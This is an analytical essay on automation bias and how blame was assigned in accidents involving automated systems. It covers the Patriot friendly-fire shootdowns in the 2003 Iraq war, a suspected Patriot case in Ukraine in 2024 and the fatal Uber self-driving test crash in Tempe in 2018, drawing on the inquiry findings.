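Two soldiers in a control van run a Patriot battery's engagements. The computer compares the flight profile and other characteristics of each object on the radar, called a track, with stored criteria for each type of threat. It is more likely to classify an object as a missile if the object does not answer an identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge. The soldiers see the result as a symbol on a screen. A battalion command post supervises several batteries and collects their reports, as long as communications work.

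The soldiers' next step depends on the operating mode. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, explains the modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, the battery will not fire until an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it will fire unless an operator stops it. An operator can also abort a missile in flight. The mode matters most when a crew is slow or unsure, because hesitation spares the target only in semi-automatic mode.

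Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s built to intercept the first missiles of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, in air that friendly aircraft also use, and the Army at first told units not to use the automatic mode. That changed with the 1991 Gulf War, when Patriot engaged Iraqi Scuds, ballistic missiles that arrive too fast for a person to work through each step of an engagement. Hawley's main complaint is that the mode is nearly all-or-nothing, with few chances for an operator to influence an engagement once it is under way.

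### The Tornado

The Tornado was the second of a pair returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait at 02:48 local time on 23 March. Its pilot had just begun his descent and was at 17,938 feet when the missile struck. Neither he nor the navigator had started to eject.

According to the Ministry of Defence, the Patriot crew had been watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared for an anti-radiation missile coming directly towards them. They challenged the track by IFF (identification friend or foe) and got no answer. Believing they were under attack, they fired. The British board of inquiry wrote that the crew launched the Patriot missile, but did not say which mode the battery was in. It found that the crew had complied with the rules of engagement for self-defence.

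The sources disagree about how long the crew had. The British board put it at about one minute. Hawley (2007) put it at less than ten seconds in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*. (MANPRINT is the Army's programme for designing equipment around the soldiers who use it.) In a minute, a crew might have been able to query a neighbouring battery, but in ten seconds they could do little more than look at the symbol again. The two figures may count from different moments, such as the track's first appearance and its classification as a missile. The board's figure probably deserves more weight, because the board had the aircraft's data recorder and the witness statements, while Hawley mentioned his in passing four years later.

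### Eight contributory factors

Five of the board's eight contributory factors concern Patriot and how the US Army used it.

The board thought the Patriot's criteria for classifying anti-radiation missiles were too broad. They covered the many such missiles available worldwide, not just the known threat from Iraq, and a jet starting its descent into Ali Al Salem met them.

The rules of engagement let a battery fire in self-defence at an anti-radiation missile, but they were "not robust enough" to keep a friendly aircraft from being classified as one and engaged. In practice, permission to fire depended on the computer's classification, so the rules could be no more reliable than the software.

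Patriot doctrine was to fire early and trust the system. This crew was fully trained, but its training had dealt with generic threats and had not concentrated on those specific to Iraq or on recognising false alarms.

**Autonomous operation.** The battery's communications equipment was still in transit, so it could reach battalion headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery that had voice and data links.

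**Patriot's IFF procedures.** Coalition aircraft used two kinds of IFF (identification friend or foe), an unencrypted code called Mode 1 and an encrypted one called Mode 4. The battery could send Mode 4 challenges, but nobody had loaded its Mode 1 codes. The board suspected that the missing data link had made the codes hard to obtain. If so, one late shipment led to two of the eight factors.

Ground crew tested the Tornado's Mode 4 IFF before engine start and found it working. An RAF missile unit that regularly checked departing aircraft also reported no fault. But the board found no firm evidence that the jet responded to any IFF challenge during the mission. It thought a power supply failure was the most likely explanation, and it learned that some such failures produced no cockpit warning. The navigator had checked the switches at the right times, and the board ruled out that he had turned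 the system off.

The crew flew the published heights and speeds for a return to base. The planners might have chosen a different route if they had considered where the Patriot batteries were and which arcs their missiles covered. There was a procedure for aircraft whose IFF had failed, but a crew could follow it only if they knew about the failure.

**Instructions.** The board found the instructions to aircrew about flying without IFF misleading. Its published summary does not explain how.

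Some factors pass the counterfactual test better than others. The board was surest about the missing Mode 4 reply. It claimed only that the missing Mode 1 codes made the accident more likely, and even that is doubtful. If a power failure had disabled the whole transponder, the jet would not have replied in Mode 1 either.

The soldiers in the van decided very little of this. They could have waited, but that would have gone against their doctrine. Software engineers had written the criteria, and commanders, trainers and planners had decided most of the rest before the battery switched on its radar.

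The board had no authority over most of those people. Its published recommendations mostly concern British equipment and practice, beginning with research into how the Tornado's IFF could fail. The RAF commander who reviewed the report added an airborne IFF check after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every type of failure. On Patriot, the board could only ask that the American investigators receive its report and that British liaison officers follow up on what the Americans did.

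US Central Command also investigated the shootdown. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* reports that Central Command found the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement when they fired. It found no negligence, and nobody was charged or disciplined. Central Command treated the crew's compliance as settling the question of fault, while the British board agreed that the crew had complied but counted the rules among the causes.

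### The F/A-18

After a Patriot battery shot down the Tornado, commanders ordered batteries to keep their launchers on standby. The computer could stay in automatic mode, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. Hawley thought the commanders wanted a second look before each engagement.

On 2 April two F/A-18s were flying back from central Iraq to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives Central Command's account of what followed. A Patriot battery near Karbala reported one of the jets as an Iraqi missile to the battalion's command centre, which also labelled it a missile. Seconds later a battery closer to the front made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for the battery and the troops it was protecting. The reports made the soldiers at all three posts "increasingly confident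 that they were all detecting the same hostile missile". Two interceptors destroyed the jet and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

The agreement between the three posts was weaker evidence because they had not judged independently. Each had heard the others' reports, and all three used the same type of system, so a fault common to Patriot radars or software could have misled them all.

The investigators did not explain how anyone could confuse a jet with a much faster missile. According to Hawley, electromagnetic interference had produced a false ballistic missile track, unrelated to the jet. The tactical director at the command centre ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant the batteries to prepare, but they were in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired. He either did not know this would happen or forgot in the rush. As the interceptor neared the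 point where the missile should have been, it switched on its seeker and found White's aircraft.

Hawley's version explains more of the facts, but he cites no document for it, and in his 2007 study he had described the jet itself as misclassified. Central Command's version implies that people mistook an aircraft for a missile, while Hawley's implies that they may never have considered the aircraft at all and that the officer was wrong about what his own equipment would do.

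Central Command said that soldiers had broken procedure. Its summary, quoted in NBC News Clone's *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, stated that "proper procedures for obtaining launch status were violated", but named neither the procedure nor the person. The preceding sentence of the summary states that the command centre "ordered the targeted battery to launch status and two Patriot interceptor missiles were launched". The Washington Post paraphrased this as an order to launch two missiles, but the original wording describes an order to change the battery's status and does not identify who or what launched the missiles. That fits Hawley's account of a computer firing as soon as a launcher was ready. The violation therefore probably concerned how the command centre brought the launchers out of standby, though no published finding confirms this.

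Central Command did not release the summary until more than 20 months after White's death because its chief, General John Abizaid, had asked for a review of the findings. A spokeswoman told The Washington Post that no disciplinary action was warranted and that she did not know the review's outcome. But Hawley writes that a later Army board recommended a general officer reprimand, a formal rebuke from a general, for the tactical director because he had not stopped the engagement after launch. Hawley does not say whether the reprimand was issued. He considered it unwarranted and a clear case of hindsight bias, since the director and the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

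The time available supports Hawley. According to NBC News Clone, White's father said that less than ten seconds passed between when his son saw the launches and when the jet was destroyed. An officer who believed a ballistic missile was about to hit American troops would have had to change his mind and abort within that time. The father, a former combat pilot, did not hold the soldiers responsible.

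### Nine missiles among 41,000 sorties

The Defense Science Board's task force worked from August 2003 to June 2004 and examined Patriot's performance throughout the war. It called the missile defence a substantial success. Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none caused damage or death. The task force also looked at the two shootdowns and at a third incident, in which an American pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it. It cautioned that there was often too little data to establish exactly what had failed, but it identified three shortfalls.

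One problem was Mode 4 IFF (identification friend or foe), which had "performed very poorly". Training exercises had already shown this many times, and the task force was puzzled that there had never been enough support for a proper fix. Another was the lack of a shared air picture. Patriot, the Aegis ships and the AWACS radar aircraft did not have the links and software to exchange and match their tracks, although officials tended to assume this happened routinely. A battery could be "very much alone".

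The remaining shortfall was in how Patriot operated. The system was largely automatic, and the Army had trained operators to trust its software. The Defense Science Board accepted that heavy missile attacks would require such a design. But in 30 days of war, coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in the same skies as only nine enemy missiles.

That ratio explains how a system can make very few errors and still be dangerous. Two wrongful engagements in 41,000 sorties is a rate of about 0.005%, or one in 20,500. But American Patriot units carried out only 11 engagements in the war, so the same two errors make up 18% of them. If *M* is the number of enemy missiles, *S* the number of friendly sorties and *f* the chance that a sortie ends in a wrongful engagement, and if the system engages every missile, then the share of engagements that hit friends is

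*fS* / (*M* + *fS*).

With *M* = 9 and *fS* = 2, the share is 2/11. The same error rate gives very different results in other wars:

| Enemy missiles | Friendly sorties | Expected wrongful engagements | Share of all engagements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 41,000 | 2 | 18% |
| 9 | 4,100 | 0.2 | 2% |
| 900 | 41,000 | 2 | 0.2% |

The automatic mode made sense for a war like the one in the last row. In the war the Army actually fought, bringing the share below 1% would have required an error rate about 22 times lower, or roughly one in 450,000 sorties.

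These figures are rough. Many sorties never came near a Patriot, and others passed several. With about 60 batteries deployed, the Defense Science Board put the possible sightings of friendly aircraft in the millions, so the error rate per sighting was lower still. With only two events, a 95% confidence interval for the expected number of such errors runs from about 0.2 to 7. If Hawley's later account of the F/A-18 is right, that error began with a false track, so its likelihood had no simple relation to the number of sorties.

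The error rate for anti-radiation missiles was worse than 18%. All nine genuine engagements were against ballistic missiles, and the only one of the 11 targets mistaken for an anti-radiation missile was the Tornado. The British board's complaint about the broad criteria concerns the same problem, because the computer was searching for a weapon that Iraq was unlikely to fire, in airspace full of friendly jets.

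The crew in the control van could see none of this. The symbol showed them what the computer had concluded, but not how often the computer was wrong in that airspace. Patriot engaged 11 targets in the war, and a soldier who accepted the label every time would have been right about nine of them. Doubting the label in any of those nine cases could have let a missile through. The people who chose the criteria and the doctrine were much better placed to weigh these odds.

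### How the crews came to trust the machine

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss, asked Hawley's laboratory for help because he was worried about his operators' "lack of vigilance" and "absolute trust in automation". The Army's boards of inquiry had already gone through the shootdowns step by step, but Vane wanted to know how the air defence branch had reached a point where the shootdowns were almost inevitable. Hawley's team read documents from the boards, interviewed specialists and watched crews train.

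Hawley's 2007 account begins with what he calls undisciplined automation. Designers automated whatever they could and left the rest to the operators, with little attention to what those tasks were, whether people could do them, or how the Army should train operators for them. Patriot misclassified tracks in a series of operational tests. Software upgrades did not fully fix the problem, and information about it did not reach the crews' training or tactics. Hawley quotes the Army's classified reports, which refer to a "fascination with and blind faith in technology".

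Success against the Scuds in 1991 then turned this faith into a culture of "trusting the system without question". Training, which the boards criticised for "rote drills versus the exercise of high-level judgment", made this worse by producing crews who were good at routines and believed they were ready for combat. The branch also tended to put inexperienced people in key posts in the battery's van and at the battalion command post. Hawley argues that the conditions for automation bias were in place by the time the war began.

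Hawley quotes the Army board as calling Patriot "too lethal to be placed in the hands of crews" with such limited training, which is harsher than anything in the published findings. The Army had set the standard to which the crews trained, though the remark can sound like a verdict on the crews themselves. Hawley warns against laying too much blame on the operators or their support staff. He traces their shortcomings to decisions that concept developers, software engineers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier.

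Automation bias describes the organisation better than it describes the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, because the crew did check the computer's classification by IFF. The jet's transponder had failed, so the lack of a reply misled them. The check was also not independent, because the computer had already used the lack of a reply in its classification. Even a more sceptical crew would have needed a working data link, or more time, to find better evidence.

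In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning the Army against relying on the automatic mode, and he talked with system and training developers several times without result. His laboratory published a version of the paper 13 years later as *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005). A warrant officer on the investigating team told him that the 1992 paper had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot" in Iraq. *Not by widgets alone*, in Armed Forces Journal, calls it the most surprising thing about the laboratory's assessment that "there really were no surprises".

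The Defense Science Board separately found that exercises had exposed the IFF problem, which supports Hawley's account, although he has an interest in saying he predicted the accident. Hawley also criticised his own profession. His team reviewed some 20 years of human-factors assessments and test reports on Patriot and found that many of the problems of 2003 had begun to appear in earlier results, but the specialists had not raised the alarm. The usual response was to call such problems training issues that units could fix later, and most were never fixed. The Army had assumed that operators would compensate for Patriot's known classification errors, but no test checked this. The assessments did not mention the Vincennes, although human-factors researchers had discussed the case widely and its lessons applied directly.

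The shootdowns are therefore not a good example of a responsibility gap. Nobody could have predicted that Patriot would destroy this Tornado on that night, but people in the Army's test and development organisations had evidence that the system misidentified one kind of track as another.

### Whether more operator control helped

The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more involvement and control, with new software, displays and training to support this. Hawley's team similarly proposed that the Army redesign the automation so that soldiers made the firing decisions, and that it develop more expert crews.

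The loss of the F/A-18 shows how adding human control to an automated system can fail. After Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders kept launchers on standby until the tactical director ordered them off it. This gave the director formal control over whether Patriot fired. But nobody had redesigned the automatic mode around the new step, and the director misjudged what his order would do.

After White's death, the Air Force, which has operational control of Patriot units, barred them from firing, even in self-defence, without its specific permission. No Patriot fired again during the campaign, but no more ballistic missiles came either, so the rule went untested. According to Hawley, a ballistic missile often leaves too little time to ask for permission. Similar restrictions were still in force in 2017.

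A better test came in 2006, when the Army tested a major software upgrade. It also added a fire coordination centre to the battalion command post because it believed that two people in a van could no longer manage engagements alone. The new centre resembled the combat information centre of an Aegis cruiser. Hawley's team watched the test unit complete its training events without reaching the required performance. During the test, simulated shootdowns of friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, were "still all-too-frequent". Army evaluators concluded that the upgraded system required more of its operators than the Army's training standard provided. Hawley writes that these problems were mostly ignored in the request to release the software to units.

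By 2017 he saw some real changes. He thought the most important was that the Army now accepted that Patriot could be wrong. The Army had also added more oversight of firing decisions. Crews practised situations like those of 2003 and learned how to question the computer's classification. But their courses were not much longer, and soldiers still moved to other posts before they became proficient. Operational tests still produced the same kinds of errors, especially when events departed from the script.

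Hawley's evidence on training and staffing comes from one close observer and includes no error rates from the later tests, so it cannot show how much safer Patriot became. It does show that the Army rewrote procedures and added scenarios to a course, but did not adopt the much more expensive measure of keeping skilled people in the same job for years. Hawley argues that an operator without that expertise makes little difference, and that a poorly trained crew leaves the Army with "a de facto fully automated system".

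Hawley also doubts that training alone can solve the problem, and he calls it unreasonable in many respects to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably. If he is right, a rule that gives a soldier the final decision may do more to determine whom the next inquiry blames than to prevent the next shootdown. Yet he does not want to abolish the automatic mode. Operators could not keep up with an attack by many missiles at once if they had to approve every shot.

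Some organisations may manage the same kind of technology better than others. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, compares the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis and identifies training, processes and policies as the factors that influence automation bias. But the Gettysburg's crew also relied too much on faulty equipment in 2024, so the Navy's approach does not always prevent over-reliance.

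### A suspected case in Ukraine, 2024

On 26 August 2024 Oleksii Mes, a Ukrainian pilot, died when his F-16 crashed during a mass Russian missile and drone attack. Mariana Bezuhla, deputy head of the Ukrainian parliament's defence committee, cited unnamed sources who said that a Patriot had shot it down, and demanded punishment for those responsible. The air force commander accused her of defaming the air force and discrediting American arms manufacturers. He lost his post the same day. Michigan Public (2024) reported that the air force did not directly deny the claim.

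Later reports conflict on whether a Patriot shot down the Ukrainian F-16. Kyiv Independent's *F-16 fighter jet unlikely shot down by friendly fire* cites two senior American military officials, quoted in the New York Times, who said a Patriot was probably not the cause. The Wall Street Journal later reported that it may have been. The newspaper's sources suggested that Ukraine's Patriots lacked the Link 16 data network, according to EurAsian Times' *Patriot Missile Shot Down Ukraine's F-16 Fighter Jet*. If so, the battery had a gap in its air picture much like the one in Kuwait in 2003.

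Ukraine's State Bureau of Investigation opened criminal proceedings and commissioned 11 expert examinations, including military, engineering and computer studies. 112.ua reports that the bureau will decide what the cause was, and whether any officials were responsible, only after the experts finish.

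## The Uber test car death in Tempe, 2018

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. According to Wired's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022), no self-driving car had killed a pedestrian before. Unlike the Patriot system in Iraq, which gave its crews a wrong answer that they acted on, the car's computer never settled on a classification of Herzberg, and the operator who was supposed to catch its mistakes was looking down.

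The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had equipped with its own automated driving system, which was meant to do all the driving on routes the company had mapped. Because the system was still in development, an operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. She was on her second lap of an 11.2-mile test loop, and the car had been driving itself for 19 minutes. The road was dry and lit by street lamps.

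### The last six seconds

The NTSB reconstructed the crash from data that Uber supplied. The first classification in the table came from radar, and the rest came from lidar, which measures distance with laser light. "Other" means an unknown object.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path | Car's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None | None |
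| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the left lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between left lane and stationary | None |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | None |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her |
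| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Can no longer steer around her; holds back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alarm and plans a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | – | Operator takes the wheel |

The car slowed by a few miles per hour just before the impact only because it was due to turn right at the next junction. Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

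Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it treated her as a new object and discarded her past positions. Without them it could not calculate her speed or direction, so it predicted that she would stay where she was. When a classification lasted a little longer, the software assumed a typical goal for that type of object. Vehicles and bicycles usually follow their lane, so it predicted that she would travel up the left lane beside the car. Neither prediction put her in the car's lane until 1.5 seconds before impact.

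The software could recognise pedestrians, but the goals it could assign them did not include crossing the road away from a crosswalk. It never classified the victim as a pedestrian. If it had done so and kept that classification, it could have predicted her crossing from her speed and direction, even without that goal.

Uber had prepared its operators for jaywalkers better than it had prepared its software. Instructors trained operators with motorised dummies on a closed course, and operators told investigators that they encountered jaywalkers on the job. Uber's cars had also driven this route about 50,000 times. The company therefore had reason to expect people to cross between junctions, and the NTSB faulted it for failing to manage the risk that its software would misread a person doing so.

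### Why the car did not brake hard

Uber's software could slow the car by no more than 7 metres per second squared (m/s²), about three-quarters of the deceleration the Tempe police found the car could reach on that road. It could also increase the deceleration by no more than 5 m/s² each second. If avoiding a collision required exceeding either limit, the software classified the situation as an emergency.

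In an emergency, the software delayed braking for one second. This pause, called "action suppression", gave the software time to check whether the hazard was real and look for another path, and the operator time to take over. The car made no sound during the pause. Uber told the NTSB that it had added the pause because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently. Uber had some reason for concern, because another vehicle had run into the back of its test car in 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents in autonomous mode. The NTSB's figures do not show how many of those 25 followed sudden braking.

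After the pause, the car braked as hard as its limits allowed if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm and slowed gently, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to soften an impact. In Tempe, the pause began 1.2 seconds before impact and ended 0.2 seconds before, when the car could no longer stop in time.

Uber later removed the pause and let the car brake hard to reduce the force of a crash. It reported no increase in false alarms. But by then it was testing only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at 25 mph or less, so this result does not show that its original concern was unfounded at 45 mph.

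False alarms are a better reason for holding back the brakes than for keeping the car silent, since needless braking can throw people forward. Too many needless chimes, though, would teach operators to ignore them. An alarm at the start of the pause would have made almost no difference to Vasquez, who looked up on her own only 0.2 seconds later, about one second before impact. A warning had to come earlier to help her, and the car had a device that could have given one.

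The XC90 came from the factory with forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians. Both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo said this was because their radars used the same frequencies and might misread each other's signals, and because the brake controller could not choose between conflicting commands from the two systems. They solved both engineering problems within nine months of the crash. Uber moved its radars to another frequency, and the companies agreed on rules for which system would take priority. No federal rule required the Volvo equipment, so switching it off was legal. The NTSB found that in some respects Uber's system was worse at avoiding collisions than the Volvo system it replaced.

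### How much difference braking would have made

A short calculation shows how much the pause mattered. At 1.2 seconds before impact the car was travelling at 43.2 mph, or 19.3 metres per second, and had about 22 metres left to cover. Suppose it had braked at Uber's maximum of 7 m/s² from that moment, with no delay while the brakes built up. Its speed *v* on reaching Herzberg would have been given by

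*v*² = 19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22 ≈ 64,

so *v* is about 8 metres per second, or 18 mph. The actual impact speed was 39 mph. A car at 18 mph carries about a fifth of the energy it has at 39. It would also have arrived about 0.4 seconds later, enough for someone at a normal walking pace to move another half a metre.

The assumption about how quickly braking builds up matters a great deal. Under Uber's limit, the brakes would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach a deceleration of 7 m/s², which was longer than the time left.

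| Braking that starts 1.2 seconds before impact | Speed on reaching Herzberg |
|---|---|
| None (what happened) | 39 mph |
| Up to 7 m/s², with the build-up limit of March 2018 | 35 mph |
| Up to 7 m/s², with the looser build-up limit Uber set after the crash | 24 mph |
| 7 m/s² at once | 18 mph |
| 9 m/s² at once, the rate the police measured | Stops about a metre short |

Removing the pause alone would have cut the impact speed by only about 4 mph. Most of the lost braking came from the limit on how quickly braking could increase. The last row assumes the car braked instantly and about as hard as it could, so it shows what was physically possible rather than what any real system would have done.

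Volvo simulated what its own equipment would have done in 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. The warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, and automatic braking would have started 1.4 seconds before. With no reaction from the driver, the car missed her in 17 runs because it slowed enough for her to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

These results may overstate how well the equipment would have performed. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. In the three collisions, the car also slowed by more than 30 mph, although the NTSB says the system could reduce speed by at most 28 mph to protect a pedestrian. But Volvo's results have independent support from Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, which recreated the crash on a closed course with a standard XC90 and a dummy pushing a bicycle.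 The car either avoided the dummy or slowed down a great deal before hitting it.

The warning may matter even more than the braking in dividing blame. It would have sounded 1.5 seconds before Vasquez looked up. If she had braked as hard as the car allowed within about 1.3 seconds of the warning, the car would have stopped short of Herzberg. That is little time for someone whose foot may not have been near the pedal, but Uber had switched off a warning that might have made up for her distraction.

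### The operator and her employer

A camera facing the driver's seat recorded where Vasquez was looking. The car was moving for 31.5 of its 39 minutes on public roads, and for 34% of that time she was looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. Her longest downward glance lasted 26.5 seconds and came on the first lap, on the stretch of Mill Avenue where the crash later happened. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times, seven times for at least three seconds. She looked down for the last time six seconds before impact and kept her eyes there for five seconds.

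The police obtained records from the streaming service Hulu. Sperling (2018) reports that the records showed the safety driver's account streaming the talent show *The Voice* for about 42 minutes before the crash, and that in the video she appeared at times to smirk or laugh while looking down.

Vasquez has denied watching the show. She told NTSB investigators that her personal phone was in her purse, that her work phone was on the passenger seat, and that she had been using the tablet Uber provided for reporting problems. The tablet's data showed no input from her near the time of the crash. Her lawyers gave a different account in court five years later, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). They said she had been reading a staff messaging program on the work phone on her right knee while the show played on her personal phone on the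 passenger seat.

The phone she had put in the console was outside the camera's view, so the video does not show what she was looking at. Her two accounts conflict, which counts against her. If the second is true, though, messages from Uber were drawing her attention away from the road, which Uber had told her to watch. In both accounts her eyes were off the road, and Uber banned operators from using any phone while driving.

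Uber knew that operators were breaking this rule. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 of them using phones, retrained nine and fired nine. According to Wired, one fired operator had designed the poster warning staff not to use their phones. Other operators probably went uncaught, because managers seldom checked the videos and usually did so only after someone had reported a colleague. Vasquez's supervisor did not mention reviewing any of hers.

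When Vasquez began training, each car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to log events on a laptop. In September and October 2017 Uber gave both jobs to a single operator. It told the NTSB that the new tablet made logging easy enough for one person, and that the change let it put more cars on the road. The NTSB accepted that the tablet made logging simpler. But an operator now had to look away from the road to use it, and no second person was there to notice if the operator looked away for another reason.

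Former employees told Wired that the company's leaders wanted staff to "crush miles". By late 2017 the fleet was covering 84,000 miles a week. Some staff heard that Uber had removed the second operator to save on labour, but Uber says cost played no part. Jonathan Barentine, who trained the operators, said his colleagues were "very uneasy" about the change. Two operators whom Uber fired for taking photographs at work said they would never have done so with a second person in the car. They had an interest in saying this, but one would expect a second person to have that effect.

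On 13 March 2018, five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, an operations manager in Uber's self-driving truck division, emailed a warning to executives and lawyers. He wrote that some of the car operators appeared to lack training, and that in February they had been damaging nearly one vehicle every two days. He wanted Uber to return to two people per car and run a much smaller fleet.

Google had encountered the same problem in 2013, when it let employees commute in its prototype cars on condition that they watched the road. They typed on their phones, curled their eyelashes and fell asleep, and Google ended the trial within weeks.

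### Safety culture as a cause

The NTSB traced Uber's failings to an inadequate safety culture, meaning the shared values and habits that shape how an organisation handles risk. The self-driving division had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations had taken on that job without experience in safety management. The phone ban was part of a longer policy booklet, and operators did not sign it. The company had a drug-testing policy but never tested Vasquez, even after the crash, when her supervisor came to the scene. The police found no sign that she was impaired.

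It is hard to test whether a better safety culture at Uber would have prevented the crash, but easier to test the effects of the decisions that culture led to. A safety manager would have had reason to object to a car with one operator, no collision warning and no regular check on the cameras. The NTSB reasoned this way, treating each safeguard as one layer of protection and asking what remained after Uber removed it, which by March 2018 was only Vasquez's attention.

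The NTSB recommended that Uber finish building a formal safety management system, which aviation already used. Such a system has four parts: written policies, a process for assessing risks, regular checks that the controls work, and training and communication. Uber had already begun by hiring managers from the safety field, putting two people back in each car, and installing a camera that sounded a chime and alerted a supervisor when the driver looked away for several seconds.

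Blaming a culture also has the drawback of attributing the failure to an organisation without saying who made which decision. The NTSB's causal statement describes one person who failed to watch the road, and then Uber's procedures, oversight and mechanisms. It does not mention the person at Uber who decided to remove the second operator.

### Why the operator came first

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her personal phone had distracted her throughout the trip. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against automation complacency as contributing factors. The other contributing factors were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and the Arizona Department of Transportation's insufficient oversight of testing.

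Neither list includes the software's failure to recognise Herzberg. The driving system appears in the statement only as something Vasquez should have been watching. The NTSB discussed the software's faults at length but treated them as normal in a system under development, so it asked who had guarded against them.

There is a good case for giving Vasquez the most blame. Uber created her job because it expected the software to fail, and her most important task was to watch for those failures. She knew phone use was forbidden. Nothing blocked her view of Herzberg. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond.

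If anything, that estimate is cautious. According to the NTSB, a driver who came out of the last curve, 243 feet from the point of impact, could have stopped in time by braking hard within 1.9 seconds. The NTSB seems to have calculated this by subtracting the two seconds a full stop takes from the time to impact at a steady speed. But a car braking to a stop covers only about half the distance it would cover at a steady speed, so the driver would have had about 2.6 seconds. The police visibility test is weaker evidence than it seems, because the officer who spotted a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet away was driving at 5 mph and knew what to look for.

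The case against this order starts with the NTSB's finding that the operator's distraction was "a typical effect of automation complacency", the drop in attention that comes with a system that usually works. She had completed the route in autonomous mode 73 times (including two laps that night, according to Wired). If her behaviour was typical, Uber could have predicted it, and replacing her would have left much of the risk in place.

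NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt opened the meeting that adopted the crash report by calling the mistakes of both the operator and the driving system "symptoms of a deeper problem". He meant Uber's safety culture, according to Transport Topics' *NTSB Slams Uber Self-Driving Car Unit’s Safety Culture* (2019). The board then named the operator's mistake as the probable cause and the safety culture as a contributing factor.

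Bruce Landsberg, the vice chairman, agreed with the finding but added a statement. He wrote that the crash was "predictable and avoidable" and that only its exact time and place were unforeseeable. He criticised Vasquez for using her phone, noted her 73 trips, and ended with "Automation complacency!" He used the same words about Uber's managers, who had removed the second person because testing was going well. This means that the people who designed the safeguards had the same weakness as the person they were relying on, even though they had months to think about the risk rather than seconds.

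In *Death By Uber 4*, the human-factors expert Marc Green calls the NTSB's ranking of causes astonishing. He suggests that the NTSB followed an old transport-safety convention that treats the event closest to the accident as the probable cause and earlier conditions as contributing factors. That convention would only partly explain the ranking, because Herzberg's decision to cross was also close to the impact, and the NTSB ranked it below the operator's inattention.

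Green prefers to ask who had the most time and knowledge to prevent the death. By that standard, he considers both Uber and Herzberg more responsible than Vasquez, and he thinks Herzberg's behaviour was probably the major cause. She could have waited for a gap in the traffic, and blood tests found a level of methamphetamine that strongly suggested impairment. But the answer this standard gives depends on how many possible causes one considers. A brick path on the central reservation led towards the place where she crossed, although signs told pedestrians not to cross there. The city replaced the path with rocks after the crash. The NTSB described the path but did not list it as a factor.

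Green also argues that nobody could watch the same dull road attentively for 73 laps. That is probably right, but it is a better excuse for a wandering mind than for watching a television show. The operator began streaming the show at 9:16 p.m., a few minutes before the car reached public roads, so starting it was not a gradual lapse of attention during that drive. The NTSB called her long look away on the first lap "deliberate engagement in visual distraction". Green and the NTSB could both be right, since dozens of uneventful trips can lead a person to expect that nothing will happen and so choose to start a show.

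The evidence supports naming the operator's inattention as a cause. It justifies ranking her inattention above Uber's decisions only if the last chance to prevent an accident counts for more than earlier ones, and the NTSB did not explain why it should. The board could have listed Uber's reliance on a single, unchecked operator first and her distraction second without changing any of its 19 findings.

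Access to the investigation was also unequal. Uber's self-driving division, two Volvo companies and the Arizona Department of Transportation were parties to it, while Vasquez was not and only gave an interview. Uber supplied most of the data, met investigators to discuss its reforms and ran a simulation in which its newer software recognised Herzberg 4.5 seconds before impact and prevented the crash. Investigators still criticised Uber and Arizona, but in three of the findings they credited Uber for changes it made after the crash. Vasquez had no comparable way to dispute the finding that her personal phone had distracted her.

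### Prosecution and settlement

On the night of the crash, a police officer told Vasquez that the case could in theory become criminal but that he did not expect it to, Wired reports. Tempe is in Maricopa County, whose prosecutors had worked with Uber on a public safety campaign. To avoid a conflict of interest, they passed the case to neighbouring Yavapai County, according to the law firm Jones Day (2019).

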